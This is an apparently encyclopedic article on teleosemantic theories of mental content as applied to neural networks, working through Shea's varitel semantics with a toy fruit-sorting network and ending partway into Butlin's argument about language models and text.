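# Teleosemantic accounts of what neural network representations mean

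## What it takes for an internal state to mean something

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, can be about something beyond itself. These theories hold that a state means what it has the function of tracking, and that it has this function because of a history of selection or learning. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published early versions in 1984, with animals and people in mind. Others have since applied the idea to artificial neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, which engineers often describe as "representing" things.

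Suppose such a network learns to sort photographs of fruit. During training, one of its internal states is active for every ripe fruit, all of which are red. Is the state about ripeness, redness, or pixel values? If someone then shows the network a ripe green fruit and the state stays off, is the state right or wrong?

Whether the state is wrong depends on what it is about. If it is about ripeness, it has missed a ripe fruit, but if it is about redness, it has made no mistake. A photograph of an unripe green fruit under a red lamp also switches the state on. The fruit is not red, so the state is in error if it is about redness, but the pixels have reddish values, so it is accurate if it is about pixel values. Philosophers call what a state represents its content, and a state with content can be accurate or inaccurate in this way. In the training photographs, ripeness, redness and reddish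 pixel values always occurred together. So if anything settles the content of this state, it must be more than a list of the occasions on which the state was active.

### Why correlation is not content

Smoke usually comes from fire, so a ranger who sees smoke can infer a fire. If the smoke comes from a fog machine, the ranger may be wrong, but the smoke itself cannot be. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the word "indication" for a strict version of the relation between smoke and fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, an event indicates a state of affairs, in Dretske's sense, only if that state of affairs obtains, so nothing can misindicate.

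A representation can misrepresent things by presenting them as they are not. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing along a street and sees it as a cat. The person's brain is in a state whose target on this occasion is the paper but whose content is a cat. This is an error because the content doesn't match the target, and any theory of content has to allow for such mismatches.

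Scientists often talk about representation in a way that doesn't account for error. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word. On the loosest usage, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues test this usage on someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the view and then reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so a measure of information cannot detect the error.

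If a state meant whatever causes it, it could never be wrong. Suppose cats usually cause a certain state in Joan, but one evening a small fox causes it. The state would then have meant "cat or small fox" all along, and Joan would have made no mistake. This is called the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction. Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in a 1984 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, which uses "dog or blow to the head" as its example of the unwanted content.

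Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to machine learning. They criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they all approximate the same underlying reality. The evidence for the hypothesis is that different models have similar patterns of activity. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity does not explain why a given state represents one thing and not another. The objection holds however close the similarity is, since two fruit sorters could agree on every photograph and their agreement would not determine whether their states represent ripeness or redness.

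Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two sources of doubt about what a state represents. The first is the causal chain that produces the state. In the fruit sorter, the fruit reflects light, the camera turns the light into pixels, and the pixels trigger the state, which might be about any of these links. The second is that several properties can occur together at a single link, as redness and ripeness do in the same fruit. Artiga argues that each may need its own solution, so a theory that shows the state is about the fruit rather than the pixels may still be unable to determine whether it means "red" or "ripe".

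### Functions that come from history

Teleosemantic theories use the notion of a function to explain how a representation can be wrong. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals to survive, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a side effect. Philosophers call this kind of function a selected-effect function, meaning an effect that earlier items of the same type had and that explains why selection favoured the type. Most add that the selection must be fairly recent, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, even though its ancestors used their forelimbs to fly.

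A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on the history of hearts, not on what this one can do now. That is why it counts as a defective heart rather than another kind of organ. An item can even have a function it hardly ever performs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

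Most teleosemanticists accept learning, as well as natural selection, as a history of this kind. In learning, a response persists because of the reward it brought. But they usually require that the process not depend on anyone's thoughts or intentions, because they want to explain how thoughts get their meaning in the first place. A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designers intended it to, and an explanation of meaning that began from the designers' intentions would be circular. Neural networks have designers as well as a history of learning. Nicholas Shea, whose theory is the one philosophers have most directly applied to artificial systems, allows both design and learning to supply functions.

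### The frog, the fly and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, such as a fly in a pond or a pellet in a laboratory. Both trigger the same state of the frog's visual system, so on a simple causal theory the state means "fly or pellet". Teleosemanticists instead ask why frogs still have this state. It helped their ancestors catch food, and pellets played no part in that. The state therefore has the function of tracking food, and it misrepresents when a pellet triggers it.

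Papineau puts the proposal in a general form. The consumer is the part of a system that uses a representation to do its own job, such as the mechanism that aims and fires the frog's tongue. If the consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to bring about a result E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. Vervet monkeys, for instance, look up when they hear the troop's eagle call, and looking up has protected them only when there was an eagle. The call would still mean "eagle" even if, as Papineau imagines, clouds and aeroplanes prompted the vast majority of these calls. A state can thus be wrong most of the time and keep its content, which no account based on correlation alone could allow.

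But other descriptions besides "food" also fit the frog's history. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* shows why with an imaginary creature whose detector responds to orange round things, most of which are peaches. To put numbers on it, suppose the creature meets nine peaches and one orange ball, gains 10 units of fitness from each peach it eats, and loses 1 by grabbing the ball. If we call the mechanism a peach detector, it had nine hits and one false alarm, for a total of 90 − 1 = 89. If we call it a detector of orange round things, it had ten hits worth 8.9 on average, which also total 89. Both descriptions cover the same episodes, so their totals must match, and a tally of past benefits cannot distinguish between them.

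Each of the main theorists adds a rule for choosing the content, and the rules give different results for the frog. For Millikan, the state means whatever had to be the case for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why frogs kept it. The job is to feed the frog, and only food does that, so the state means "frog food here" and the pellet is an error. Papineau also looks to what the consumer needs, which is again food, although before 2016 he doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires have states with determinate content. Karen Neander looks at what the state responds to. A frog's eye is not sensitive to nutrition, and evolution cannot have selected a sensitivity that no frog had. The content is therefore "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented it. Error remains possible on Neander's view, since a frog with a damaged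 thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand. Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function to indicate. In 1986 he added that a creature has determinate contents about distant things only if it can learn new ways of detecting them, because learning then recruits the state to indicate the thing itself rather than a fixed list of its signs. By that standard, a frog that cannot learn new ways of detecting its prey has a state with no settled content, so there is no fact about whether it misrepresents the pellet. Dretske later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, while keeping learning as the source of contents that explain behaviour.

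The disagreement most relevant to the fruit sorter is between Millikan and Neander. A fable by Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, and there they happen to be safe from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation solely because of this safety. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here", and the kimu do not represent red at all. Pietroski finds this incredible, because the kimu would run to a red flag planted among the snorf. Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that what a state represents need not be what triggers it. A tortoise can represent something as food even though it cannot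 see that the thing is nutritious. The flag shows only what triggers the state, which Millikan never disputed, so it does not refute her reply. But it does show that a consumer-based content can be far removed from anything the creature can detect.

### Inside a neural network

Training is the history that could give a neural network's states functions, since networks have no ancestors shaped by natural selection. Judging whether it does requires knowing roughly what happens during training.

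A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from units in earlier layers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the units produce for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. Philosophers call whatever carries content a vehicle. If anything in the network carries content, the vehicle will be the activation of a single unit or a pattern of activations across many units. Engineers often describe such a pattern as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible combinations of the units' activations.

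Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on some examples and measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats the cycle many times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Ordinary training changes a single set of weights, without a population of competing networks or any offspring, and philosophers disagree about whether this is similar enough to natural selection to give anything a function.

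Language models are trained in more than one stage. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text, and the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. In preference tuning, which comes later, people compare several of the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they judged better more likely. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model typically learns to predict the human judgements, and its scores serve as the reward.

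Researchers study the activations of a trained network with probes and interventions. A probe is a small, usually very simple program that learns to read a property off the activations. If a probe can tell ripe fruit from unripe, the information is present in a form that later layers could easily use, though they may not use it. Baker and colleagues point to experimental evidence that some information a probe can decode has no causal effect in the system that carries it. An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations directly, for example by forcing the fruit sorter's state on while the network processes a photograph of an unripe fruit, and checks whether the output changes to "ripe".

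Neither method would show what the fruit sorter's state is about. On the training photographs, a probe for ripeness and a probe for redness would do equally well. Forcing the state on might show that the output depends on it, but the output could depend in the same way on a state about redness. The same problem arises in biology. As Baker and colleagues note, biologists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the snap at prey, but the argument over what its activity represents continues.

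### Content, behaviour and correct use

A state has content if it can be accurate or inaccurate. Having such a state does not imply that a network understands anything or is conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemantic theories do not usually explain how anyone grasps a meaning or becomes aware of it. Papineau argues that unconscious states can represent in the fullest sense, against a long tradition in which only conscious states have meaning of their own. A philosopher in that tradition would accept that the fruit sorter's state has content only if the content came from the network's users or the network turned out to be conscious.

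The fruit sorter raises three separate questions: what its state represents, how the network will generalise to fruit unlike any in its training, and how its concept of ripeness, if it has one, should be extended to such fruit.

Running the network on ripe green fruit shows how it generalises, but does not settle what the state means. If the state stays off, it could be about redness and correctly ignore the fruit, or about ripeness and mistakenly miss it. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot conclude from it that the state meant redness all along. A developer can call the result an error only if they already have a view about what the state means.

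How the concept "ripe" should be extended is a question about its extension, the set of things it correctly applies to, including new ones. Growers pick some tomatoes while they are green and treat them with ethylene gas, which turns them red in storage. A cook and a wholesaler might well disagree about whether these tomatoes are ripe, and each could have good reasons. The network will produce some output for a photograph of such a tomato, but that output does not make either of them right. The content of the network's state may already cover the case. Or nothing in its training may bear on gassed tomatoes, and then someone has to decide whether the label "ripe" should cover them.

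## Shea's account of representation, worked through on a small network

Nicholas Shea built his theory for systems in which many internal states combine to produce behaviour, so it applies to neural networks more easily than a theory built around how a frog catches prey with its tongue. Shea (2018) calls it varitel semantics in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. The "tel" comes from teleosemantics, and the "vari" refers to the variety of functions and of relations to the world that can fix content on his view. He applies the theory only to low-level, unconscious states, not to beliefs, desires or conscious experience. Roughly, a state has content if, by standing in a useful relation to the world, it helps a system perform one of its functions. Most of the theory consists of definitions that make this rough statement exact.

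To show how the definitions work, we can give the fruit sorter a pressure pad and a smell sensor as well as its camera. After training, one unit in its first layer fires for red fruit, another for soft fruit and another for fragrant fruit. A single output unit in the second layer fires when at least two of those units are firing, and an arm then drops the fruit into a box. During training, a taster bit into every fruit the arm chose and always reported correctly whether it was ripe. The training program adjusted the weights to fit these reports. The fruit is more varied than in the original photographs, since some ripe fruit is green and some unripe fruit is red.

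### What the system has the function of doing

Shea starts by defining a robust outcome function. An output F is a robust outcome function of a system S if and only if S produces F in response to several different inputs and under a variety of outside circumstances that could affect whether it succeeds. An output can be a movement or something the movement brings about, such as a ripe fruit landing in the box. The sorter produces that outcome when a fruit is red and soft, red and fragrant, or soft and fragrant. If the light is too dim for the camera, the sorter can still get a ripe fruit into the box by using its feel and smell.

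This condition excludes a ball that constantly shakes itself and so ends up at the bottom of a shallow crater. The ball gets there from many starting points, but its shaking does not depend on any input. The condition also excludes a plant that closes its flowers in the evening in response to temperature alone. Slightly different temperatures don't count as different inputs, because a single detector registers them all. If the plant also responds to fading light, Shea counts the closing as robust.

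Robustness says nothing about why the system produces the outcome, and history has to supply that. F is a stabilised function of S if and only if producing F has contributed systematically in at least one of three ways:

- directly, to the evolutionary success of systems that produce F;
- through learning, to S's disposition to produce F;
- directly, to the survival of S, where S is an organism.

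Shea uses a list because a single general formula would count too many effects as functions. The philosopher Larry Wright had proposed that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. Suppose a gas hose leaks, and the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to mend it. The leak continues because of its own effect, so by Wright's formula, leaking gas is the hose's function. It is not a function by Shea's definition, because the hose does not evolve or learn and is not an organism. The word "systematically" in the definition excludes lucky accidents, and "directly" excludes intermediate steps. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help it survive, but only getting the grape does so directly.

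Learning can create a function that evolution would not favour. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new function, although pressing the lever doesn't help it survive or reproduce. Of the processes listed, only learning applies to the sorter. Shea holds that training gives networks functions because it replaces weights that produce incorrect behaviour and keeps those that produce correct behaviour, though philosophers dispute whether gradient descent is the right kind of learning.

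On Shea's definition, F is a task function of S if and only if F is a robust outcome function of S and either F is a stabilised function of S or someone intentionally designed S to produce F. The design alternative covers artefacts that no feedback could have produced, such as a robot that finds its way to a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. Shea then sets design aside, because explaining content by a designer's intentions would be circular. Putting ripe fruit in the box is a task function of the sorter on both grounds, since its engineers wanted ripe fruit and the taster's reports reinforced choosing it.

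### Which correlations are available

The other half of the theory concerns relations between internal states and the world. The simplest is correlation. An item *a* in state F carries correlational information about *b* being in state G if and only if P(G*b* | F*a*) ≠ P(G*b*), that is, if the probability of G given F differs from the overall probability of G. The information is exploitable if F raises the probability of G throughout some region, or lowers it throughout, for a single reason. A region is usually a stretch of space and time, but it can be any collection of cases.

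Shea requires a single reason in order to exclude coincidences. He imagines a shade of green that marks a dangerous bacterium when it appears on meat. The same shade on leaves happens to mark a toxin that protects the plant from being eaten. Someone who falls ill from green meat and then avoids green leaves is right to do so, but only by luck, because the reason the colour indicates danger in meat doesn't apply to plants.

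In the sorter's case, suppose that 30% of all fruit is ripe, and that the output unit fires for 90% of ripe fruit and 5% of unripe fruit. The probability that a fruit is ripe, given that the unit fires, is then

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89.

Suppose also that 80% of ripe fruit and 15% of unripe fruit are red, and that the colour unit always detects red. The numbers for 1,000 fruit are as follows.

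| State of the unit | Ripe fruit | Unripe fruit | Probability of ripeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output unit fires | 270 | 35 | 0.89 |
| Output unit silent | 30 | 665 | 0.04 |
| Colour unit fires | 240 | 105 | 0.70 |

When either unit fires, the probability that the fruit is ripe is well above the base rate of 0.3, so both units carry exploitable correlational information about ripeness. The output unit also carries information about redness, softness and much else. It correlates most strongly with the presence of at least two of the three signs, since it fires exactly when a fruit has at least two, as long as the sensors are working. If a state meant whatever it correlated with most strongly, the output unit would mean "has at least two of the signs", and it would represent all 35 unripe fruit correctly.

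### From correlation to content

Shea chooses among correlations by what they explain. Unmediated explanatory information, or UE information, is the exploitable correlational information in a system's components that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions through an algorithm those components implement. Explaining this performance means explaining how the outcome was stabilised in the past, how the system produces it robustly, or both. A component that carries UE information about a condition C represents C. Shea offers this as one sufficient condition for content and allows that there may be others.

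The definition excludes correlations that don't help explain how the system performs its task, however strong they are. Its reference to an algorithm excludes systems that achieve an outcome without calculating over internal states that correspond to relevant features of the world. "Unmediated" excludes correlations that explain success only with the help of a further correlation. For example, the frog's visual state correlates with little black things, but this explains the frog's survival only if we add that little black things near frogs are usually food. The state's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains survival without that addition.

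The same reasoning gives the output unit the content "ripe". The network came to have its present weights because the taster kept reporting that the chosen fruit was ripe. The correlation with "at least two of the signs" is stronger, but that does not matter, because it helps explain the weights only together with the fact that such fruit is usually ripe. Shea also argues, against Jerry Fodor, that selection can favour one of two properties that always occurred together, because selection is a causal process and the two properties can differ in what they cause. In the original photographs every ripe fruit was red, but if the feedback depended on ripeness, then ripeness rather than redness stabilised the behaviour.

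He makes a similar point with a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools of water. Nearly all the pools in its habitat are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the look and smell of the plants. Shea says the frog represents water, because a pool outside a pitcher plant would serve just as well. On some theories, it would instead represent pitcher plants, since the plants explain why those sights and smells go together.

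The colour unit needs a different argument, because colour plays no direct part in explaining why the taster approved. Shea's later reply to critics, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a method for working out what states earlier in the processing represent. The method is to find conditions in the world that jointly make the final condition likely, in a pattern that matches how the earlier states jointly cause the final state. Redness, softness and fragrance fit, because any two of them together make ripeness likely, and any two of the corresponding units together make the output unit fire. The colour unit therefore represents redness. If all three units meant "ripe", the pattern would not match, because the truth of just one would guarantee that the fruit was ripe, yet two units must be active before the output unit fires.

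The case for colour is less secure than this suggests. Shea also offers a fallible evidential test for what a component represents. The best candidate is the correlation whose strengthening would most improve the system's performance and whose weakening would most harm it. The test correctly favours ripeness for the output unit, but it seems to favour ripeness for the colour unit too. That unit already detects red perfectly, so its correlation with red cannot be strengthened, whereas the sorter would make fewer mistakes if the unit fired for all and only ripe fruit. Shea can answer that the test applies only after we have assigned different correlations to different components, and that it is evidence of content rather than a definition of it. Still, someone could reasonably describe this network as combining the votes of three unreliable ripeness detectors.

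The case that the unit represents colour would be stronger if the sorter used it for a second task. Suppose the sorter also uses the unit to separate red-skinned varieties of apple from green-skinned ones, with separate feedback for this task. If the unit tracked ripeness instead of colour, ripe green apples would end up in the wrong crate. Redness now helps to explain how the sorter does both tasks, while ripeness helps to explain only one. Shea expects that, in general, the more kinds of processing use a perceptual state, the more likely it is to represent a perceptible feature such as colour or shape.

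### What counts as an error

With contents assigned, we can count the sorter's mistakes. For every 1,000 fruit, the output unit fires for 35 unripe ones and so misrepresents them as ripe. When the unit is silent, the probability that the fruit is ripe falls to 0.04. If silence represents "not ripe", the unit also misrepresents the 30 ripe fruit it misses, for a total of 65 errors.

The colour unit correctly represents all 105 of the red but unripe fruit as red, although it contributes to some of the sorter's wrong choices. Reddish pixels correlate with ripeness only because they usually come from red skin, so the unit represents the colour of the fruit and not the pixel values. It would therefore be in error about a green fruit under a red lamp.

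None of these errors requires a broken part. When an unripe fruit is red and soft, every unit works as it did at the end of training, yet the output unit misrepresents the fruit. Neander, by contrast, holds that a frog snapping at a pellet does not misrepresent it, because the frog's detector has not malfunctioned. For Shea, the environment alone can make a state false. He also accepts a conclusion that Paul Pietroski found incredible, that the kimu represent the snorf-free direction if they are as simple as the systems in the book.

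### Representing by structure

Structural correspondence, like correlation, can ground content in varitel semantics. In a structural correspondence, a relation V among items inside a system matches a relation H among things in the world. A map, for example, represents a town as lying north of a river by placing one mark above another. Correspondences are even easier to find than correlations. Under some pairing or other, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India.

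Shea therefore calls a structural correspondence exploitable only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V and if H and the things it relates are significant to the system, given its task functions. A UE structural correspondence is an exploitable one that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions through an algorithm that the items and V implement. Given such a correspondence, two items that stand in V represent that the corresponding things stand in H.

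His main example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains "place cells" that fire when the rat is at particular locations. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one after another, even while the rat sits still. On the interpretation of the evidence that Shea accepts, the rat uses these sequences to work out short routes to food, so activation in close succession represents closeness in space. The honeybee's dance fails the test. Dances for similar directions resemble each other, but a bee that watches a dance flies where it indicates without comparing it with others, so the dance represents through correlation alone.

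A researcher might find that two similar kinds of fruit produce neighbouring patterns in an artificial network's activation space. Under Shea's sensitivity requirement, this closeness represents the similarity of the fruit only if later layers use it to perform the task. Huh and colleagues cite the likeness between different models' activations in support of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but this likeness does not show that any model uses the shared structure.

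### Shea on trained networks

Before he developed varitel semantics, Shea proposed a theory of content for feedforward networks, in which activity passes from input to output without looping back, in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). Philosophers, who then called such systems connectionist, agreed that a representation in one of them is usually spread over a whole layer, but Shea thought they had misidentified the vehicles. He took the vehicles to be clusters in the space of possible activations. Each cluster is a group of nearby patterns that the network produces for different samples. The proposal built on Paul Churchland's "state space semantics", which located content in the same space.

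In Shea's thesis, what a cluster represents depends partly on inputs and outputs and partly on the circumstances in which the cluster developed. Both features reappear in his later theory. Since clusters form during training, Shea could explain how a network gains new representations. He considered making content depend less on development, but thought this would weaken the reason for ascribing content to the network at all.

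In the book, a network's training history matters because training stabilises functions. Shea uses networks to distinguish his view from Fred Dretske's, which is otherwise similar. In Dretske's account, an internal state already correlates with something, such as the location of a peanut, and learning then connects that state to behaviour. But a network with random weights may have no useful state to connect. The correlation develops while training is shaping the behaviour, and Shea's varitel semantics allows for this.

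The book's main worked example of a network is ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories that John Kruschke published in 1992. Its input nodes respond to features such as size and brightness, each "exemplar node" in the middle layer becomes active for a particular object, and its output nodes correspond to categories. Shea supposes that someone has trained ALCOVE to put objects into box A or box B, and asks what an exemplar node represents. The node's activity correlates most strongly with a pattern of input activity, then with the visual features of one object, then with the presence of that object, and then with the features typical of category A. Its weakest correlations, which are equally strong, are with membership of category A and with the object's ending up in box A. Shea answers that the node represents the particular object, even though some of the other correlations are stronger.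 On this reading, the network follows an intelligible procedure, going from features to an individual object and from that object to a category.

Shea concedes that the evidential test does not decide between the object and the category here. If the network mistakes one member of category A for another, the object still goes into box A, so a better correlation with the category would help just as much as a better correlation with the object. He chooses the object on the grounds that the sequence "features, object, category" gives a better understanding of how the network works than "features, category, category".

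ALCOVE also shows why Shea's account doesn't use the idea of a consumer, which Millikan and Papineau rely on. It is hard to say which part of a network with many layers is the consumer of a given state, and harder still in a brain full of loops. Shea looks instead at how all the components perform the task together.

### Does the theorist choose the content?

Frances Egan accepts much of this apparatus, including that the internal structures are real, that they correlate with things in the world, and that these facts explain behaviour. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) objects to the step that selects one correlation as the content. Flies cause the frog's cell to fire, and so do small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. All three dependences are objective, and the frog exploits each correlation as much as the others. If we have already described the frog's task as getting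 nutrients, an explanation that mentions nutritious objects is simpler and more transparent. But the preference for simple explanations is the theorist's, so an account of content as part of nature cannot rely on it.

Shea replies that Egan is looking at the wrong causes. She lists things that make the cell fire, whereas his test concerns what made the behaviour persist. He describes a rat that sets off in a certain direction from a location L and finds food, which reinforces the whole routine. There may also have been a black dot on the floor at L. Being at L is a cause of the rat's success, because from L that direction leads to food, whereas the dot is not a cause and can enter the explanation only as a sign that the rat was at L. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but only the mass tips the scales. An explanation that cites the actual cause may well be more transparent,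 but Shea says that the cause, not the transparency, fixes the content.

This reply seems right for the sorter's output unit. Dyeing a ripe fruit green would not change the taster's report, but replacing it with an unripe fruit that is just as red and soft would. Ripeness therefore affected the training in a way that colour did not, regardless of which one a theorist chooses to mention. However, the report also causes the changes to the weights, and does so more directly than ripeness. This makes no practical difference while the taster is always right, but it would if the taster could be wrong.

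Egan's objection is stronger against ALCOVE. Both readings of the exemplar nodes seem to fit the causal facts, including the recipe for earlier states, because a single active exemplar node is enough to settle the category on either reading. The advantage of "this object" over "category A" is that it gives us a better understanding, which is the kind of consideration Egan calls pragmatic. Shea also allows that the causal facts may not settle the choice between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", but he thinks a little indeterminacy is appropriate in such a simple system.

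Egan has a second objection, which would hold even if the causal facts always selected a single content. She argues that the theory can explain everything it does without the word "represents". On her view, when a scientist says that a cell represents an edge, this is shorthand for saying that the cell reliably responds to the boundaries of objects. Content is a helpful gloss on the explanation, not part of it. Shea answers that correlations show how a system produces an outcome, but that we also need the history of stabilisation to explain why the outcome counts as a success. But Egan could add that history to her causal account and still leave out content. In the book, Shea says that anyone who accepts the whole cluster of facts has conceded all he needs, and that only the label "representation" remains in dispute, but Egan denies that the disagreement is verbal.

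The neuroscientist John Krakauer raised a related worry, that Shea's theory finds representations in systems too simple to need them. In a further reply, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2021) accepts that content may explain very little in such systems but maintains that they have it. He points out that predators alone can explain why the moths in a dark forest are mostly dark, yet natural selection is still taking place. The fruit sorter is one of these simple systems. An engineer could explain all of its behaviour from its wiring and training record, but on Shea's view it would still be a fact that the output unit misrepresents 35 unripe fruit. For Egan, saying that the unit misrepresents them is a convenient way to summarise the wiring and the record. She has since defended her position in the book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*,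 Mace and Roskies describe her realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content as "uneasy bedfellows".

### Do the two halves fit together?

Varitel semantics combines a system's history with facts about how it works now. In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Nicolás Sánchez doubts that this combination is stable. Sánchez begins with robustness, which Shea added so that his theory would ascribe representations to fewer systems than ordinary teleosemantics does. If robustness is a weak requirement, any behaviour that natural selection has stabilised will meet it, so adding it excludes nothing. The plant that closes its flowers suggests a stronger requirement, that a system have at least two channels of information about the same thing. But then we can discover whether a system is robust by examining how it works, and it is unclear why its history should matter to whether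 it warrants a representational explanation.

In correspondence that Sánchez reports, Shea answers that robustness and stabilisation are different concepts, but that laws of nature connect them and robustness comes in degrees. Shea also makes this connection in print, saying that processes such as selection and learning tend to favour systems that produce useful outcomes robustly, and that calculating over internal states is a good way to do that. Sánchez objects that a theory separating representational systems from others needs a definite line, and that a lawful connection between two facts does not show that both are necessary for representation.

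Requiring a definite line seems too strict, since a difference of degree can still be a real difference. The question about history is harder. Shea's best answer, which he gave to Egan, is that we can tell from a system's design that it reliably brings about some outcome, but not that failing to do so would be a mistake.

Sánchez makes a parallel argument about content. He says that in a theory with two ingredients, each must help to settle something the other leaves open, but he finds that correlation sometimes settles the content by itself. Many animals have a brain system whose activity varies with the number of items they see or hear. Shea says that this system represents number in general, rather than the number of objects or of tones, and describes its task as reporting how many items there were. Sánchez objects that we can describe the task this way only if we have already decided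 that the system represents number in general. The book contains a reply. In animal experiments, the experimenter decides what earns a reward. If the reward depends on number, whatever the items are, then the task concerns number, and we can know this before we know anything about what the brain represents.

Sánchez also argues that feedback adds nothing once correlation has narrowed the options. If a state correlates with "red spherical object or apple", for example, rewarding the system for catching things will make it a catcher of red spherical objects or apples, so feedback doesn't remove the "or". This is true if every catch earns a reward, but not for the fruit sorter, whose taster approved ripe fruit and rejected unripe fruit that looked, felt and smelled the same.

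A second sorter shows more clearly how training history affects what a network represents. Its judge is a grocer who reports whether customers bought the fruit, and the customers choose by colour, feel and smell without caring about ripeness. Training could leave this machine with the same weights as the first. On Shea's theory, its output unit represents fruit that customers will buy, so it makes no mistake when it fires for an unripe fruit that someone then buys. A researcher who probed the two networks and intervened on their units would find no difference between them. To learn which of them was wrong about an unripe fruit, the researcher would have to find out who judged the fruit during training.

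## The view that predicting text gives a network contents about text

In pre-training, the only standard for a language model's output is the token that actually comes next in the text. If a network's states get their contents from its history, and that history contains only text, then the states would seem to be about text. A state that becomes active whenever a text mentions a rash would represent the word "rash" and the words that tend to accompany it, not a skin condition.

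The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued for this conclusion from the function of a whole language model. Fintan Mallory reached a similar one by analysing a much simpler system, whose contents can be worked out with a little arithmetic.

### From the function of the whole to the contents of the parts

Butlin's example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on hundreds of billions of words and released in 2020. It suits the argument because the original version went through pre-training only. Butlin asked whether such a system could understand English. Understanding "I have a rash" requires, among other things, the concept of a rash, and having that concept requires states that represent rashes. So he needed to know what GPT-3's states could represent.

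Butlin starts from the idea that a descriptive representation has, roughly, the function of carrying information about how things are. The parts of a designed or evolved system get these functions from the function of the whole. A part has the function of carrying information about a condition because the system does its job better when its behaviour depends on that condition. If we know what a system is for, we can work out what information it needs, and so what its states are likely to represent. Butlin admits that such inferences are uncertain, but thinks they are good enough to decide this case.

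GPT-3's function was to continue a text in a probable way. To do this, it needed to register the words in its input and their order, and to have enough information about the statistics of word sequences to calculate what was likely to come next. Butlin also mentions evidence that models of this type represent grammatical properties. None of this information is about skin, so he concludes that GPT-3 could apparently represent the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but not the things they refer to.

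This conclusion does not depend on how sophisticated the model's inner workings are. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy criticised language models because the models' states cannot support ordinary uses of words, such as describing one's surroundings or choosing what to say to achieve a goal. Butlin replies that one could imagine a next-word predictor that worked in a much more human-like way. His argument would presumably still apply to it, since its function would be the same.

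### Correct answers to trivia questions

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, without first seeing any sample answers. It might have done this by representing facts about the world or by representing which sentences are likely. Suppose it correctly answered that Richard I was king of England immediately before John. It might have represented that John succeeded Richard, or that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Either would produce the right answer, because likely sentences are often true. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions.

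When a network repeats common misconceptions, this shows that its task rewards matching the text, but not that it lacks states about anything else. A historian who had to guess what most people would write about King John would also repeat their mistakes, despite knowing better.

Shea's theory provides a stronger reply, because it holds that a correlation fixes content only if it explains the system's success without the help of a further correlation. If every book in the training text had said that John succeeded Henry II, training would have favoured "Henry II" regardless of whom John actually succeeded. The facts about English kings explain GPT-3's success only together with the further fact that people usually write the truth about them. Books are sometimes wrong, unlike the fruit sorter's taster. Other philosophers reply that a network may predict text best by tracking the world the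 text describes, in which case its training could select for states about that world.

### Proper and expedient functions

Someone could also object that people used GPT-3 to answer questions, so answering them was one of its functions. Butlin responds by distinguishing two kinds of function. An artefact's proper function is the intended performance that guided its production or modification, and so caused its properties. An expedient function is a use that did not influence the artefact's form. A screwdriver's proper function is to turn screws, and opening paint tins is an expedient function, because nobody shaped the blade for that purpose.

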